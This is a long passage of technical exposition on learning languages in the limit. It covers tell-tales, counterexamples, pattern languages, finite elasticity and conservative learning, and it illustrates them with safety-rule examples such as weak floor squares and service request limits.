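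In Jain and Kinber's own model, the learner receives a text, and whenever its guess contains non-members of the target, a teacher gives it one of them as a counterexample. Every indexed family is learnable in this way. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits the positive examples and counterexamples so far, and if that guess is a proper superset of the target, a counterexample immediately rules it out. If an endless floor has exactly one weak square, the learner can begin by guessing that every square is sound. The only possible counterexample is the weak square, so one change of mind is enough, whereas no fixed number is enough from text alone.

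For the service with an unknown limit, the number of guesses the learner needs depends on which counterexample the teacher gives. If the limit is 5 and the learner guesses ℕ, the teacher might answer 6 or 1,000. Jain and Kinber show that one change of mind is enough if the teacher always gives the smallest counterexample, but that no fixed number is enough otherwise. After the answer 1,000, the learner can still find the limit in about ten more guesses by halving the range each time.

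If the learner acts on its guesses, a counterexample may come in the form of an accident. A supervisor who reviews each guess first can prevent the accident, and doesn't need to give an example. In *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, Jain and Kinber found that it is enough to tell the learner that its guess is too broad. They also found classes for which counterexamples cannot replace a full informant, but these classes are not indexed families.

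Negative examples alone are sometimes enough to learn a class. Shinohara (1985), in *Inductive Inference from Negative Data*, studied learners that see only non-members of the target, which amounts to learning its complement from positive examples. The service with an unknown limit is easy to learn in this way. The learner guesses that there is no limit until it sees a refused number, and then guesses that the limit is one below the smallest number refused so far. The class of all finite sets, by contrast, is learnable from positive examples but not from negative ones. Suppose the target is the set of unsafe squares, which contains only square 7, and the learner sees only safe squares. However many it sees, there may be a second unsafe square among the rest. Shinohara likewise found that learnability from positive data does not guarantee learnability from negative data, though some nontrivial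 classes are learnable from either.

### What labels do not provide

Even with an informant, a learner can't always determine when it can safely stop. In the table, the labels 5+ and 6− happen to leave only one candidate, so a learner could safely announce its answer. But if the target is ℕ, every label is a +, and infinitely many finite candidates still fit after any number of labels, so a learner can never announce ℕ without the risk of being wrong.

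Labels also don't limit how long learning takes. The informant may repeat 0+ a million times before it shows a negative example. Lange and colleagues explain that, when the examples may come in any order, no computable function of the target's length bounds the total learning time. A bound that also depends on the length of the examples means little, since a learner can meet it by delaying its final guess until it has seen examples that are long enough.

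Requiring the learner to compute each guess quickly achieves little by itself, because any program that learns a class can be turned into one with fast updates. At step n, the new program runs the old one for n steps on each beginning of the data and returns the latest guess the old one has finished computing. The new program learns the same class in the limit, but takes more data to do so.

Learning can become much harder if every guess must also agree with all the labels so far. A pattern language, for example, is the set of strings that fit a template with variables. Lange and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether any template fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP. They also report that some learner identifies the pattern languages from labelled strings with polynomial-time updates, but that, if P ≠ NP, no such learner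 can always agree with the data.

An argument by Martin Kummer, which Lange and colleagues include, explains part of this limitation. It applies to classes in which, for any two disjoint finite sets, some candidate contains all of the first and none of the second. Suppose a learner for such a class computes each guess in polynomial time, and each guess agrees with all the labels seen so far. As with text, each target L has a locking sequence, a finite run of labelled examples after which no further correct label changes the guess. We can test whether an item w belongs to L by giving the learner this sequence, followed by w labelled as positive. If w is in L, the label is correct and the guess stays the same. Otherwise, the learner must abandon L because L disagrees with the label.

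The learner can therefore also be used to test membership in every set in the class, with the same polynomial time bound for all of them. For example, no such learner exists for the class of all sets that have polynomial-time membership tests, because the degree of the polynomial required has no upper limit across these sets.

### Several guesses at once

A learner without labels can return several guesses instead of one. For the service with an unknown limit, two guesses are enough. One is always "no limit", and the other is the largest number in the log. This is another case of the list learning that Charikar and colleagues studied, in which the list must include a correct guess from some step on.

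Their exact condition for lists of k guesses, the *k-Angluin condition*, applies the idea of a tell-tale repeatedly:

- A set L passes at level 1 if it has a tell-tale.
- For k > 1, L passes at level k if it has a finite subset T such that every candidate L′ with T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L passes at level k − 1.

An unrestricted learner can learn a countable class with k guesses if and only if every set in the class passes at level k. At level 2, some smaller candidates may contain T, as long as each has its own tell-tale. In the example, ℕ passes at level 2 even with T empty, because the smaller candidates are all finite and so have tell-tales.

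Two guesses are no longer enough when the endless floor may have up to two weak squares. The adversary shows squares as if all were sound until the learner's list includes "every square is sound". It then picks an unshown square i and continues as if only i were weak, until the list includes "all but i". If "every square is sound" is no longer on the list, the adversary goes back to showing all the squares, including i. Otherwise, it picks another unshown square j and continues as if only i and j were weak, until the list includes "all but i and j". The list holds only two guesses, so one of the two earlier guesses must now be missing, and the adversary goes back to showing squares as if that guess were correct.

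If the learner never lists the candidate that the adversary is currently presenting, it fails on that candidate. If it always eventually lists the current candidate, the adversary returns infinitely often either to "every square is sound" or to one fixed "all but i". The adversary shows all the members of that candidate, but the learner's list omits the candidate infinitely many times.

Three guesses are enough for this floor. Charikar and colleagues show that k + 1 guesses are necessary and sufficient when up to k squares may be weak. If any finite number of squares may be weak, no fixed number of guesses is enough. If only finitely many squares are *sound*, one guess is enough, because each permitted set is then finite.

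The extra guess may also be of little practical use. For the service with an unknown limit, a program that stays within both guesses never goes beyond its log, so it behaves like a program that memorizes. Labelled data could help more, because the first negative example would remove "no limit" from the list. Charikar and colleagues make a similar comparison with ordinary classification. There, a learner with k guesses can test them on more labelled examples and keep the best, so allowing a list makes no additional class learnable.

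### Pairs with one member inside the target

Some evidence lies between a text and an informant. For example, an inspector might report that exactly one of two squares is weak without revealing which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives only such pairs. Each unordered pair contains one member and one non-member of the target. Every member must appear in at least one pair, but not every non-member must. The paper excludes targets that contain everything or nothing, because they have no such pairs.

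They prove that a countable class is learnable from these pairs if and only if

- every set in the class has a tell-tale, and
- any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, have at least one item in common and together contain every item.

Every pair includes a negative example, but a class must still satisfy the tell-tale condition to be learnable from pairs, so any class that is unlearnable from text is also unlearnable from pairs. With the even-number class, for example, an adversary can take the text that defeats a learner and pair every number in it with 1. The learner then sees the same useless negative example at every step.

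Hiding which item is the member also makes some learnable classes unlearnable. The class in which exactly two squares of the endless floor are weak is learnable from text, since no candidate contains another. Suppose the learner instead sees the pairs {2, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5}, {1, 6} and so on. These pairs are correct whether the weak squares are 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. Neither candidate contains the other, so they violate the second condition.

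When there is exactly one weak square, pairs work better than text. Every correct pair includes the weak square, so after {7, 12} and {3, 7} the learner knows that the weak square is 7 and can stop.

Pairs can also be more robust to errors. If a text may contain one false entry, no learner can learn this class, because a log that contains every square once is then a possible text for every candidate. With pairs, a learner can count how many pairs omit each square and guess the square with the lowest count. The weak square's count never exceeds the number of false pairs, while every other square's count grows without limit. Li and colleagues show that this learner succeeds with any finite number of false pairs, even if it does not know how many there are.

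## Patterns and restricted regular expressions

No learner can learn the class of all regular sets from text, because it contains every finite set along with infinite ones. Angluin therefore studied smaller classes in which a rule cannot simply list what it permits. Three clauses define her *restricted regular expressions*:

- A single letter is an expression.
- Two expressions, one after the other, form an expression.
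- An expression in brackets with a repetition sign after it is an expression.

Ordinary regular expressions also have a sign for "either this or that". Without it, every expression describes a single string or an infinite set, so Gold's impossibility theorem does not apply.

The repetition sign can mean "one or more times", as in a⁺, or "zero or more times", as in a∗. Angluin showed that the class is learnable under the first reading, but it is unlearnable under the second if the alphabet has at least two letters.

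### One or more times

Let a stand for a brake test and b for a lap of a test track. Then a⁺b permits one or more tests followed by one lap, and (a⁺b)⁺ permits one or more laps, each directly after at least one test.

Under this reading, every letter of an expression contributes at least one letter to every string the expression describes. A string of length n can therefore only come from expressions with at most n letters. Over a finite alphabet, these describe only finitely many sets, since doubling a repetition sign, as in (a⁺)⁺, changes nothing. For example, exactly eight sets in the class contain the string ab:

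ab, a⁺b, ab⁺, a⁺b⁺, (ab)⁺, (a⁺b)⁺, (ab⁺)⁺, (a⁺b⁺)⁺.

A class has *finite thickness* if every item belongs to only finitely many of its sets. Every set L in such a class has a tell-tale. It consists of any member w of L and, for each of the finitely many proper subsets of L in the class that contain w, one item of L that the subset lacks. For example, let L be (a⁺b⁺)⁺, the set of all strings that begin with a and end with b, and let w be ab. The other seven sets above are all proper subsets of L. The string aabb is missing from six of them, and abab is missing from the seventh, a⁺b⁺, so {ab, aabb, abab} is a tell-tale.

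Lange and colleagues describe a learner for classes of this kind. It lists all the candidates that contain the first example, strikes out candidates as later examples refute them, and always guesses the intersection of those that remain.

| Step | New item | Candidates left | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | all eight | ab |
| 2 | aab | a⁺b, a⁺b⁺, (a⁺b)⁺, (a⁺b⁺)⁺ | a⁺b |
| 3 | abab | (a⁺b)⁺, (a⁺b⁺)⁺ | (a⁺b)⁺ |

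The learner succeeds because it eventually rules out every candidate that lacks some member of the target. The remaining candidates all contain the target, and the target is one of them, so their intersection is the target.

This learner's guesses are also safe to act on, even before it settles, because the target is always among the remaining candidates and the guess never includes anything outside the target. After step 3, its guess excludes two laps in a row, although (a⁺b⁺)⁺ still fits the log and would allow them. The learner does not have to store the log, because it needs only the list of remaining candidates to process the next example. However, the method requires a program that can list every candidate containing a given item, which is easy for these expressions.

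### Zero or more times

If the repetition sign means "zero or more times", (a∗b∗)∗ describes the set of all strings of a's and b's, because each round can add a single letter of either kind. This is the set that loses its tell-tale. The class also contains the chain

b∗, b∗a∗b∗, b∗a∗b∗a∗b∗, …

in which each set permits one more separate run of a's than the set before. Suppose the sample is ab, abba and babab. None of these strings has more than two runs of a's, so b∗a∗b∗a∗b∗ contains all three. It is still a proper subset of the full set, since it lacks ababab. A larger sample only moves the problem further along the chain, because some string in it has the most runs, and a set in the chain permits that many. On the test track, a log kept where no rule applies will always fit some rule that limits how often a driver may go back to testing.

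The same expressions cause no problem under the first reading. Strings matching b⁺a⁺b⁺ have exactly one run of a's and strings matching b⁺a⁺b⁺a⁺b⁺ have exactly two, so neither set contains the other.

With a one-letter alphabet, even the second reading gives a learnable class, because each string is determined by its length. The expression aa(aaa)∗(aaaaa)∗ permits lengths of 2 plus any number of 3s and 5s, which gives 2, 5, 7, 8, 10 and everything above 10. The strings of length 2, 5 and 7 form a tell-tale. Any candidate inside the target that contains all three must also have 2 as its shortest length. It must then allow any number of 3s and 5s to be added, which produces the whole target.

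### Patterns with variables

Angluin's *patterns* are strings of letters and variables. A pattern describes all the strings that can be made by replacing its variables with strings, using the same string for every occurrence of a variable. For example, the pattern "copy x to backup/x" permits a copy only if the file keeps its name.

In Angluin's version, each variable must be replaced by at least one letter. A pattern is then never longer than the strings it describes, so the class has finite thickness and is learnable. The string aa, for example, fits only six patterns: aa, ax, xa, xx, xy and x. A tell-tale for xx is {aa, bb}, because the only pattern that describes aa and has a smaller language within that of xx is aa itself, which doesn't describe bb.

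Shinohara proposed in 1982 allowing variables to be empty. Finite thickness then fails, since the empty string fits every pattern made only of variables. Reidenbach, in *Discontinuities in pattern inference*, showed that learnability can also fail, depending on the size of the alphabet. The full class is unlearnable over alphabets of two, three or four letters, and he left the question open for five or more. If patterns may contain only variables, the class is learnable over every alphabet except those with two letters.

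The pattern xxyyzz shows how a two-letter alphabet differs from others. Reidenbach characterizes tell-tales in the class of variable-only patterns. If a pattern is as short as possible for the set it describes, a finite sample is a tell-tale if and only if it contains, for each variable, a string that marks that variable. A string marks x if, in every substitution that produces the string from the pattern, x receives some letter exactly once and no other variable receives that letter.

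Over the letters a and b, no string marks x in xxyyzz. Suppose the string substituted for x contains exactly one a, and those for y and z contain none. Then yyzz is an even run of b's, which zz could produce alone. We can therefore substitute x's string for y instead and leave x empty. For example, aabbbb comes from x = a, y = b, z = b, but also from y = a, z = bb with x empty. The same argument works with a and b exchanged. So xxyyzz has no tell-tale, and for any finite sample of its strings, some pattern with a smaller language also fits. For the sample aabb and aabbaa, one such pattern is xxyyxzxz.

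A third letter repairs this. The strings

- ccabbabbabbbabbb,
- ababccabbbabbb,
- abababbabbcc

mark x, y and z respectively with the letter c. The fillings of the other two variables now contain both a and b, and one variable can no longer absorb them. Reidenbach found this result counter-intuitive. In coding theory, two letters can express everything that three can, so one might expect the failure over two letters to carry over to larger alphabets.

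### Patterns that fix only lengths

A two-letter alphabet can also prevent learning when a rule compares only the lengths of strings. In an *equal-length relational pattern*, the strings that replace a repeated variable must have the same length but need not be identical. Earlier work had shown that the class in which variables may be empty is learnable over three or more letters. In October 2026, *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* settled the remaining case by showing that this class is unlearnable over two letters, even for an unrestricted learner.

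The set without a tell-tale comes from the pattern xaaxyybz. A string belongs to it if one can cut it into p·aa·q·b·r, where q is at least as long as p and the two lengths differ by an even number. For t = 0, 1, 2, …, let Lₜ be the set of strings with such a cut in which q is also at most 2t + 1 times as long as p. Each Lₜ also comes from a pattern and is strictly larger than the one before.

If p is empty, Lₜ requires q to be empty as well. A string such as aaababb, cut as aa·abab·b, therefore appears to lie outside every Lₜ. But over two letters, another cut always exists:

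- If q begins with b, that b can serve as the b of the pattern, and everything after it becomes r.
- If q begins with a, the pair aa can move one place to the right. The example becomes a·aa·bab·b, where p has one letter and q has three, so it belongs to L₁.

Every string in the set therefore belongs to some Lₜ. The set is the union of an endless chain of smaller candidates, so it has no tell-tale. If the alphabet has a third letter, c, neither move is possible for a string in which c follows aa.

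All the patterns in this proof have exactly three separate groups of variables. The paper also proves that patterns with at most two groups are learnable over any finite alphabet with at least two letters. It leaves open whether the class becomes learnable over two letters if the fixed letters of each pattern, read in order, never include aa or bb.

### Three tests for a whole class

Finding a tell-tale for each set separately can be hard. Three conditions on the class as a whole, each weaker than the one before, guarantee that tell-tales exist.

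- **Finite thickness:** every item belongs to only finitely many sets.
- **Finite elasticity:** there is no endless sequence of items w₀, w₁, w₂, … and sets L₁, L₂, L₃, … in the class such that every Lₙ contains w₀ to wₙ₋₁ but not wₙ.
- **Characteristic sets:** every set L has a characteristic set, so any candidate that contains this finite sample contains all of L.

A class has finite elasticity if it allows no infinite series in which each new item rules out a candidate that fitted all the earlier ones. A class with finite thickness cannot produce such a series. The sets L₁, L₂, L₃, … would all contain w₀, and finite thickness allows only finitely many different sets that do, so some set would have to occur twice, as Lₘ and later as Lₙ. But Lₙ contains wₘ and Lₘ does not, so they cannot be the same set.

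The converse fails for the class of all sets with exactly two items. Each item belongs to infinitely many pairs, but a series of refutations soon ends because no candidate contains three different items. The restricted expressions over one letter, under the "zero or more" reading, are another counterexample. Lange and colleagues report that these expressions have finite elasticity, although every string w fits infinitely many of them, namely w(aʳ)∗ for every prime number r.

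If a class has finite elasticity, we can build a characteristic set for any L in the class step by step. The set starts with one member of L. Whenever some candidate contains all the members chosen so far but not all of L, we add a member of L that the candidate lacks. If this never stopped, the chosen members and the candidates would form an infinite sequence of the kind that finite elasticity forbids. So the process stops, and then every candidate that contains the chosen members contains L.

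The converse does not hold, because a class can have characteristic sets without having finite elasticity. In the class {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, …, which describes an online service known to have a daily limit, every set is its own characteristic set. But the items 0, 1, 2, … rule out one candidate after another without end.

Every characteristic set is a tell-tale, but here too the converse is false, as in the earlier example of the endless floor with exactly one weak square. For an indexed family, each of the three conditions also guarantees that a program can learn the class.

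Finite elasticity is also useful when the records are coarse. In *A Note on Language Classes with Finite Elasticity*, Kanazawa proved that a class keeps this property as long as each recorded item could stand for only finitely many original ones. A class that is learnable but lacks finite elasticity may become unlearnable. In his example, the candidates are the set of all even numbers and the sets {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 3, 5} and so on. A single even number shows that the target is the even set, so the class is learnable. Now suppose the log records 0 and 1 both as 0, 2 and 3 both as 1, and so on. The even numbers become the set of all natural numbers, the other candidates become {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, and the resulting class is unlearnable.

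### Rules with several alternatives

If a rule permits anything that fits one of several templates, its permitted set is the union of the templates' sets. Wright (1989), in *Identification of Unions of Languages Drawn from an Identifiable Class*, introduced finite elasticity to deal with such rules. He proved that if a class has finite elasticity, so does the class of all unions of up to k of its sets, for any fixed k. Rules with at most k alternative patterns are therefore learnable if variables cannot be empty, and so are rules with at most k alternative restricted expressions under the "one or more" reading.

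Wright's proof relies on Ramsey's theorem: if every pair of natural numbers has one of k colours, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs the same colour. Suppose the unions had infinite elasticity. Then there are items w₀, w₁, w₂, … and unions L₁, L₂, L₃, … such that Lₙ contains all the items before wₙ but not wₙ. Number the parts of each union from 1 to k. For any i < n, wᵢ lies in at least one part of Lₙ, and the number of one such part can serve as the colour of the pair (i, n).

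Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite set H of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour, say 1. For each n in H, the first part of Lₙ contains every wᵢ with i in H and i < n, but not wₙ, because the whole union Lₙ lacks wₙ. These items and first parts form a forbidden sequence within the original class, which contradicts its finite elasticity.

The proof needs a fixed number of colours, and the result can fail if the number of alternatives has no limit. On the control panel with infinitely many buttons, the candidates were "every button" and "only button i" for each i. Each button belongs to only two candidates, so the class has finite thickness. If a rule may combine up to k candidates, any k + 1 different buttons are a tell-tale for "every button". If a rule may combine any finite number, the class contains every finite set of buttons and the infinite set of all buttons, so by Gold's theorem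 it cannot be learned from positive examples.

Wright's theorem also partly explains what happens when variables may be empty. The set described by such a pattern is a union of sets described by patterns whose variables must be non-empty, with one pattern for each choice of which variables to leave out. For xay, those patterns are xay, ay, xa and a. A pattern with k variables gives at most 2ᵏ of them, so for any fixed k, the class of patterns with at most k variables is learnable, a result that Reidenbach credits to Wright. Even over two letters, xxyyzz therefore has a tell-tale among the patterns with at most three variables, and it loses that tell-tale only when the class has no limit on the number of variables.

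## What changes when the learner must be a computer program

A learner that need not be a program can start with a tell-tale for every candidate set, but a program has to compute them. This is trivial for the multiples of k, since {k} is a tell-tale. In some other classes, every set has a tell-tale but no program can find them all.

Zeugmann and Lange give Angluin's 1980 theorem about such programs in essentially this form.

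**Theorem (Angluin).** A program can learn an indexed family L₁, L₂, L₃, … in the limit from text if and only if there is one procedure that, given any number j, lists the members of a tell-tale Tⱼ for Lⱼ.

The procedure lists the members one at a time, with any delay between them, and need not indicate when the list is complete, so an observer may never be sure that no more members are coming. The same procedure must work for every j. If each j could have its own procedure, the requirement would be trivial, because a program can have any one finite set built in.

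*Angluin's Theorem for Indexed Families of R.E. Sets and Applications* (De Jongh and Kanazawa, 1996) extends the theorem to families of sets whose members a program can list, even if no program can decide whether a given item is a member.

### Learning from unfinished lists

After n examples, the learner runs the listing procedure for n steps on each of the numbers 1 to n. Write Tⱼ(n) for the part of Tⱼ listed by then, and Sₙ for the items seen so far. The learner returns the lowest j up to n for which

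Tⱼ(n) ⊆ Sₙ ⊆ Lⱼ.

To see that this works, let j be the lowest number for the target. The sets T₁ to Tⱼ are all finite, so the procedure eventually lists them all in full, although the program cannot detect when this has happened. From then on, the program treats the first j candidates exactly as the unrestricted learner does, so the earlier proof applies.

Unlike the unrestricted learner, the program may guess a proper superset of the target. It can guess such a superset Lₖ when the few members of Tₖ listed so far have all appeared in the text. No example will ever contradict this guess, but further computation will correct it. The procedure eventually lists a member of Tₖ that lies outside the target, and because that item never appears in the text, the program drops Lₖ for good.

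### From a learner to the lists

For the other half of the theorem, Lange and colleagues sketch how to extract the lists from any program that learns the family. The idea is to search for a locking sequence, a run of examples after which no further members of the set can change the learner's guess. Given j, the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a sequence that contains one member of Lⱼ, and list that member.
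2. Search through all finite sequences of members of Lⱼ for one that changes the learner's guess when appended.
3. If the search finds one, append it, then append the next member of Lⱼ in some fixed order. List the new items and return to step 2.

The argument that proved locking sequences exist also shows that the searches can't all succeed, so some search must run forever. The sequence at that point is a locking sequence, and its items, all of which the procedure has listed, form a tell-tale. The procedure can't signal that the list is complete because it can't distinguish a search that will never succeed from one that hasn't succeeded yet.

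### A family with a trap for every program

Lange and colleagues report that Angluin also found an indexed family that no program can learn, even though every set in it has a tell-tale. We can build such a family by using the search above against each program in turn.

We number all programs 1, 2, 3, … For program k, we set aside an endless row of items k.0, k.1, k.2, … and a supply of extra items called signals. The class contains the whole row, Rₖ. We run the search against program k, with Rₖ as the set to be learned. Whenever the search has a new sequence to extend, we add a finite set called a *trap* to the class. The trap contains the row items from k.0 up to the highest one in the sequence. If the search finds a way to change the program's guess at step t, we also add signal number t to that trap, and the search moves on to a longer sequence, which gets its own trap.

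This is an indexed family, because a program can test whether signal t belongs to a trap by running the search for t steps. Every set in it also has a tell-tale. The traps are finite, so each is its own tell-tale. Every trap contains a signal except the one, if any, at which the search gets stuck. Rₖ contains no signals, so that trap is its only possible smaller candidate, and any row item outside that trap is a tell-tale for Rₖ.

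But program k cannot learn the class:

- If the search never gets stuck, it produces a text for Rₖ on which program k changes its guess forever.
- If the search gets stuck at some sequence, no further row items can change the guess after it. The program then makes the same final guess whether the sequence continues as a text for Rₖ or as a text for the trap, and it is wrong about at least one of them.

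(A program that sometimes fails to return a guess does not count as a learner.) Since k could be any program, no program learns the class.

By Angluin's theorem, no procedure can list the tell-tales either. The obvious attempt for Rₖ lists one row item outside each new trap. If the search eventually stops finding items, the list is finite and is a correct tell-tale. Otherwise the list never ends, so it is not a tell-tale, which must be finite.

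### Guesses that are right but never settle

A program can learn this family if it is allowed to switch forever between different correct guesses, as in Charikar and colleagues' version of the model. This weaker standard is called *behaviourally correct learning*. The freedom to switch doesn't help an unrestricted learner, but it can help a program because a program can't always tell whether two descriptions define the same set.

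Suppose each guess is a program that lists the members of a set. For row k, two such programs are enough until a signal appears. The first program lists the whole row. The second lists the row items in the first trap, runs the search against program k, and adds the row items of the next trap each time the search succeeds. After n examples, the learner runs the search for n steps. It returns the second program if all the data lie inside the current trap, and the first program otherwise.

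If the search gets stuck, the cautious program lists exactly the last trap. The learner settles on this program if that trap is the target. If the target is the whole row, an item outside the trap appears, and the learner settles on the bold program. If the search never gets stuck, both programs list the whole row, so the learner may alternate between them forever and still be right every time. If a signal appears, the target must be the only trap that contains it.

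Baliga, Case and Jain (1996), in *Synthesizing enumeration techniques for language learning*, proved that a program can learn an indexed family in this sense exactly when every set in it has a tell-tale, whether or not a procedure can find the tell-tales. *The Synthesis of Language Learners* (1999) calls the result surprising.

The weaker standard makes more families learnable only if guesses can list members without providing a membership test. Lange and colleagues show that if every guess must come with a test, a program that succeeds under the weaker standard can be modified to settle on one guess, so the family is learnable in the ordinary sense. At step n, the modified program compares its new guess with its old one on the first n items, and keeps the old one if the two agree on those items and the old one fits the data.

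A list of permitted actions also makes a poor safety rule if there is no test for whether an action is on it. A robot that watches the list as it is generated will eventually see any permitted action, but it will wait forever for a forbidden one, because an action that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later.

### Limits that depend on the halting problem

A program that can learn a family in the ordinary sense may still have to overgeneralize on the way. Lange and Zeugmann proved this with a family based on the halting problem, which asks whether program k eventually halts when given its own number k as input. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every k.

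The items are strings aᵏbᶻ, that is, k copies of a followed by z copies of b. We can read such a string as "z requests in one day to service k" and restate the family in terms of request limits:

- If program k halts on input k after h steps, service k may have any limit from 1 to h, or no limit.
- If program k never halts, service k has no limit.

The list of candidates has an entry for each pair of numbers k and j. The entry stands for the limit h − j if program k halts after h steps and h is greater than j, and for "no limit" otherwise. To test whether an entry permits z requests, a program runs program k for z + j steps. If program k is still running, any limit must be greater than z, so the answer is yes. If program k has halted, h is known, so the answer is easy to work out.

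A program can learn this family. At step n, it runs program k for n steps and guesses "no limit" if program k has not halted. Once program k has halted, h is known, and the learner guesses "no limit" if the log contains a number above h. Otherwise it guesses the smallest limit that fits the log.

Suppose program 3 halts after 6 steps, service 3 has a limit of 4, and the log reads 2, 4, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, … After five entries, every number that will ever appear in the log has appeared, but the learner still guesses "no limit". At the sixth entry, another 4, it finds that program 3 has halted and switches to a limit of 4. If program 3 had taken a billion steps, the learner would have permitted unlimited requests for almost a billion entries.

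Any program that learns the family must sometimes guess a proper superset of the target. If a program never did, we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would show it the log 0, 1, 2, 3, … for service k until, after some number x ≥ 1, its guess contains every number from 0 to x + 1. This must happen eventually, because the full log is a text for "no limit", which the program must learn. If program k halts after x or more steps, then x is a possible limit that fits the log so far, and the guess is a proper superset of the set with that limit. We assumed the learner never makes such a guess, so program k must halt in fewer than x steps or not at all. We can find out which by running program k for x steps.

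Every program that learns the family must overgeneralize for infinitely many services. If it did so for only finitely many, we could store the right answers for those and still solve the halting problem.

The same argument shows why some programs must take account of how many log entries they have seen. If x is a possible limit, a learner that looks only at which numbers have appeared must guess x as soon as it has seen 0 to x, because no new numbers might follow. It would therefore solve the halting problem too. The successful learner uses the number of log entries as a clock. Zeugmann and Lange point out that a close variant of the family also can't be learned by any program that remembers only its last guess and the newest example. Such a program must overgeneralize at some stage, and then it can't store the largest number it has seen.

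### Learners that never guess too much

A learner is *conservative* if it changes its guess only when the data contain an item outside that guess. If a conservative learner guessed a proper superset of the target, no example would contradict the guess, so the learner could never correct it. A conservative learner that succeeds on a class therefore never overgeneralizes on any target in it.

Angluin left open which families a program can learn conservatively. Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992) showed in *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning* that a program can learn a family this way exactly when, for some suitable list of candidates, one procedure computes a complete tell-tale for each candidate and then stops.

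Given such a procedure, the learner keeps its guess until an example contradicts it. It then looks for a candidate that fits all the examples so far and whose complete tell-tale is among them. The target contains that tell-tale, so it can't be a proper subset of the new guess.

In the other direction, a conservative learner can be used to find tell-tales. If the learner is shown the members of Lₖ in a fixed order until it returns the number k, the items shown form a tell-tale for Lₖ. If a candidate strictly inside Lₖ contained all these items, the learner would have overgeneralized by guessing Lₖ on data from that smaller set, which a conservative learner never does. The learner may never return k, perhaps because it returns another number for the same set. Zeugmann and colleagues therefore try each k for 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on, and build a new list from the attempts that succeed.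 Every set in the family still appears on the new list, since the learner must eventually return some number for it.

Finite thickness does not guarantee conservative learning. The halting family has finite thickness, because each item belongs to only finitely many of its sets, but it cannot be learned conservatively. Lange and colleagues report that finite thickness is enough if a program can also list all the candidates that contain a given item and signal when the list is complete. The restricted regular expressions meet this stronger condition if the repetition sign means "one or more times".

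The three kinds of learning differ only in what a program can do with the tell-tales.

| Tell-tales | Kind of learning | Behaviour of the learner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One procedure computes each of them and stops | Conservative | Settles on one correct guess and never overgeneralizes | Restricted regular expressions, "one or more" reading |
| One procedure lists each of them, without announcing the end | In the limit | Settles on one correct guess but may overgeneralize first | Limits based on the halting problem |
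| They exist, but perhaps no procedure lists them | Behaviourally correct | Is eventually always right but may never settle on one description | The family of rows and traps |

### Wrong guesses that only overlap the permitted set

A conservative learner can still permit something forbidden, because a wrong guess may include forbidden items and also lack permitted ones. For example, the learner for the endless floor with exactly one weak square is conservative, but it permits that square until it settles.

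Lange and colleagues also describe a variant of the halting family that shows how long such an error can last. In this variant, if program k halts after h steps, service k accepts any number of requests up to some bound below h and any number above h, but may fail in between. If h is 6 and the bound is 4, the service accepts 0 to 4 requests and 7 or more, but crashes on 5 or 6.

A program can learn this family conservatively. Its first guess for service k is the set of all numbers z for which program k does not halt in fewer than z steps. If program k never halts, this set contains every number and is correct. If program k halts after 6 steps, the set is {0, …, 6}, which is not a superset of any candidate because it lacks every number above 6. As soon as a number above 6 appears in the log, the learner can determine h and guess the smallest candidate that fits. Until then it permits 5 and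 6 requests, and thousands of small numbers may appear before a large one does. The guess {0, …, 6} is not in the class, and Lange and colleagues report that no program can learn this family conservatively if it may guess only sets from the class.

A stricter requirement rules out errors of this kind. A learner is *strong-monotonic* if each guess contains the one before it. Since the last guess is the target, every earlier guess lies inside the target and so permits no forbidden item. Zeugmann and colleagues proved that a program can learn a family this way, guessing only sets from the family, exactly when one procedure can compute a complete characteristic set for each candidate on a suitable list. Any set on the list that contains the characteristic set of a candidate L contains all of L, so the program could also decide whether one candidate lies inside another.

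For Angluin's patterns, no program can decide this. A program can learn them conservatively, but if it guesses only patterns, some of its guesses will generate strings that the target does not. The learner that guesses the intersection of all the remaining candidates avoids this problem, because that intersection need not be a pattern language.

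## Forbidden states, numerical limits and no-go regions

Many safety rules are simpler than patterns or regular expressions. They forbid a few states, cap a number or close off an area. One rule is stricter than another if the set of items it permits is a proper subset of the other's. A tell-tale for a rule is then a finite set of items the rule permits, chosen so that every stricter rule in the class forbids at least one of them. The results below are derived directly from this definition unless they are credited to a named author.

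### Finitely many states

With finitely many states, every permitted set is its own tell-tale, so every class is learnable. The smallest tell-tale may still be very large, as it was for "every square is sound" on the floor of 10,000 squares.

The same is true whenever a class allows up to k prohibitions and the rule has fewer than k. If up to three of the 10,000 squares may be weak and only two are, a tell-tale has to contain all 9,998 others, because any square left out could be the third weak one. Carts crossing squares at random would need about 98,000 crossings on average to cover them all.

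If every rule in the class forbids exactly k states, no rule's permitted states are a proper subset of another's, so even the empty set is a tell-tale for each rule. The learner can't overgeneralize by guessing one of these rules, but it still has to distinguish the correct rule from the others, which may take nearly as long.

Tell-tales are smaller when prohibitions come in groups. Suppose the floor has 100 aisles of 100 squares, and weakness always affects a whole aisle. If at most one aisle is weak, one crossed square from each aisle forms a tell-tale for "every aisle is sound", so 100 squares are enough, rather than 10,000.

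The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of features used to describe them. Thirty yes/no features, such as "door open" or "person nearby", give more than a billion combinations. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can achieve in such a space in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* Their learner receives random examples of permitted states and may also ask whether any particular state is permitted. With high probability, it must return a set that contains no forbidden states and covers all but a small fraction of future examples. The number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially with the number of features.

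The class in which at most one combination is forbidden fails this test. The learner can safely permit little beyond what it has seen or asked about, since any other combination might be the forbidden one. Yet the class is about as simple as a class can be by the usual measure, the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of items that the candidates can label in every possible way, and here it is 1. A learner that receives labelled examples and may make a few errors of either kind therefore needs very little data.

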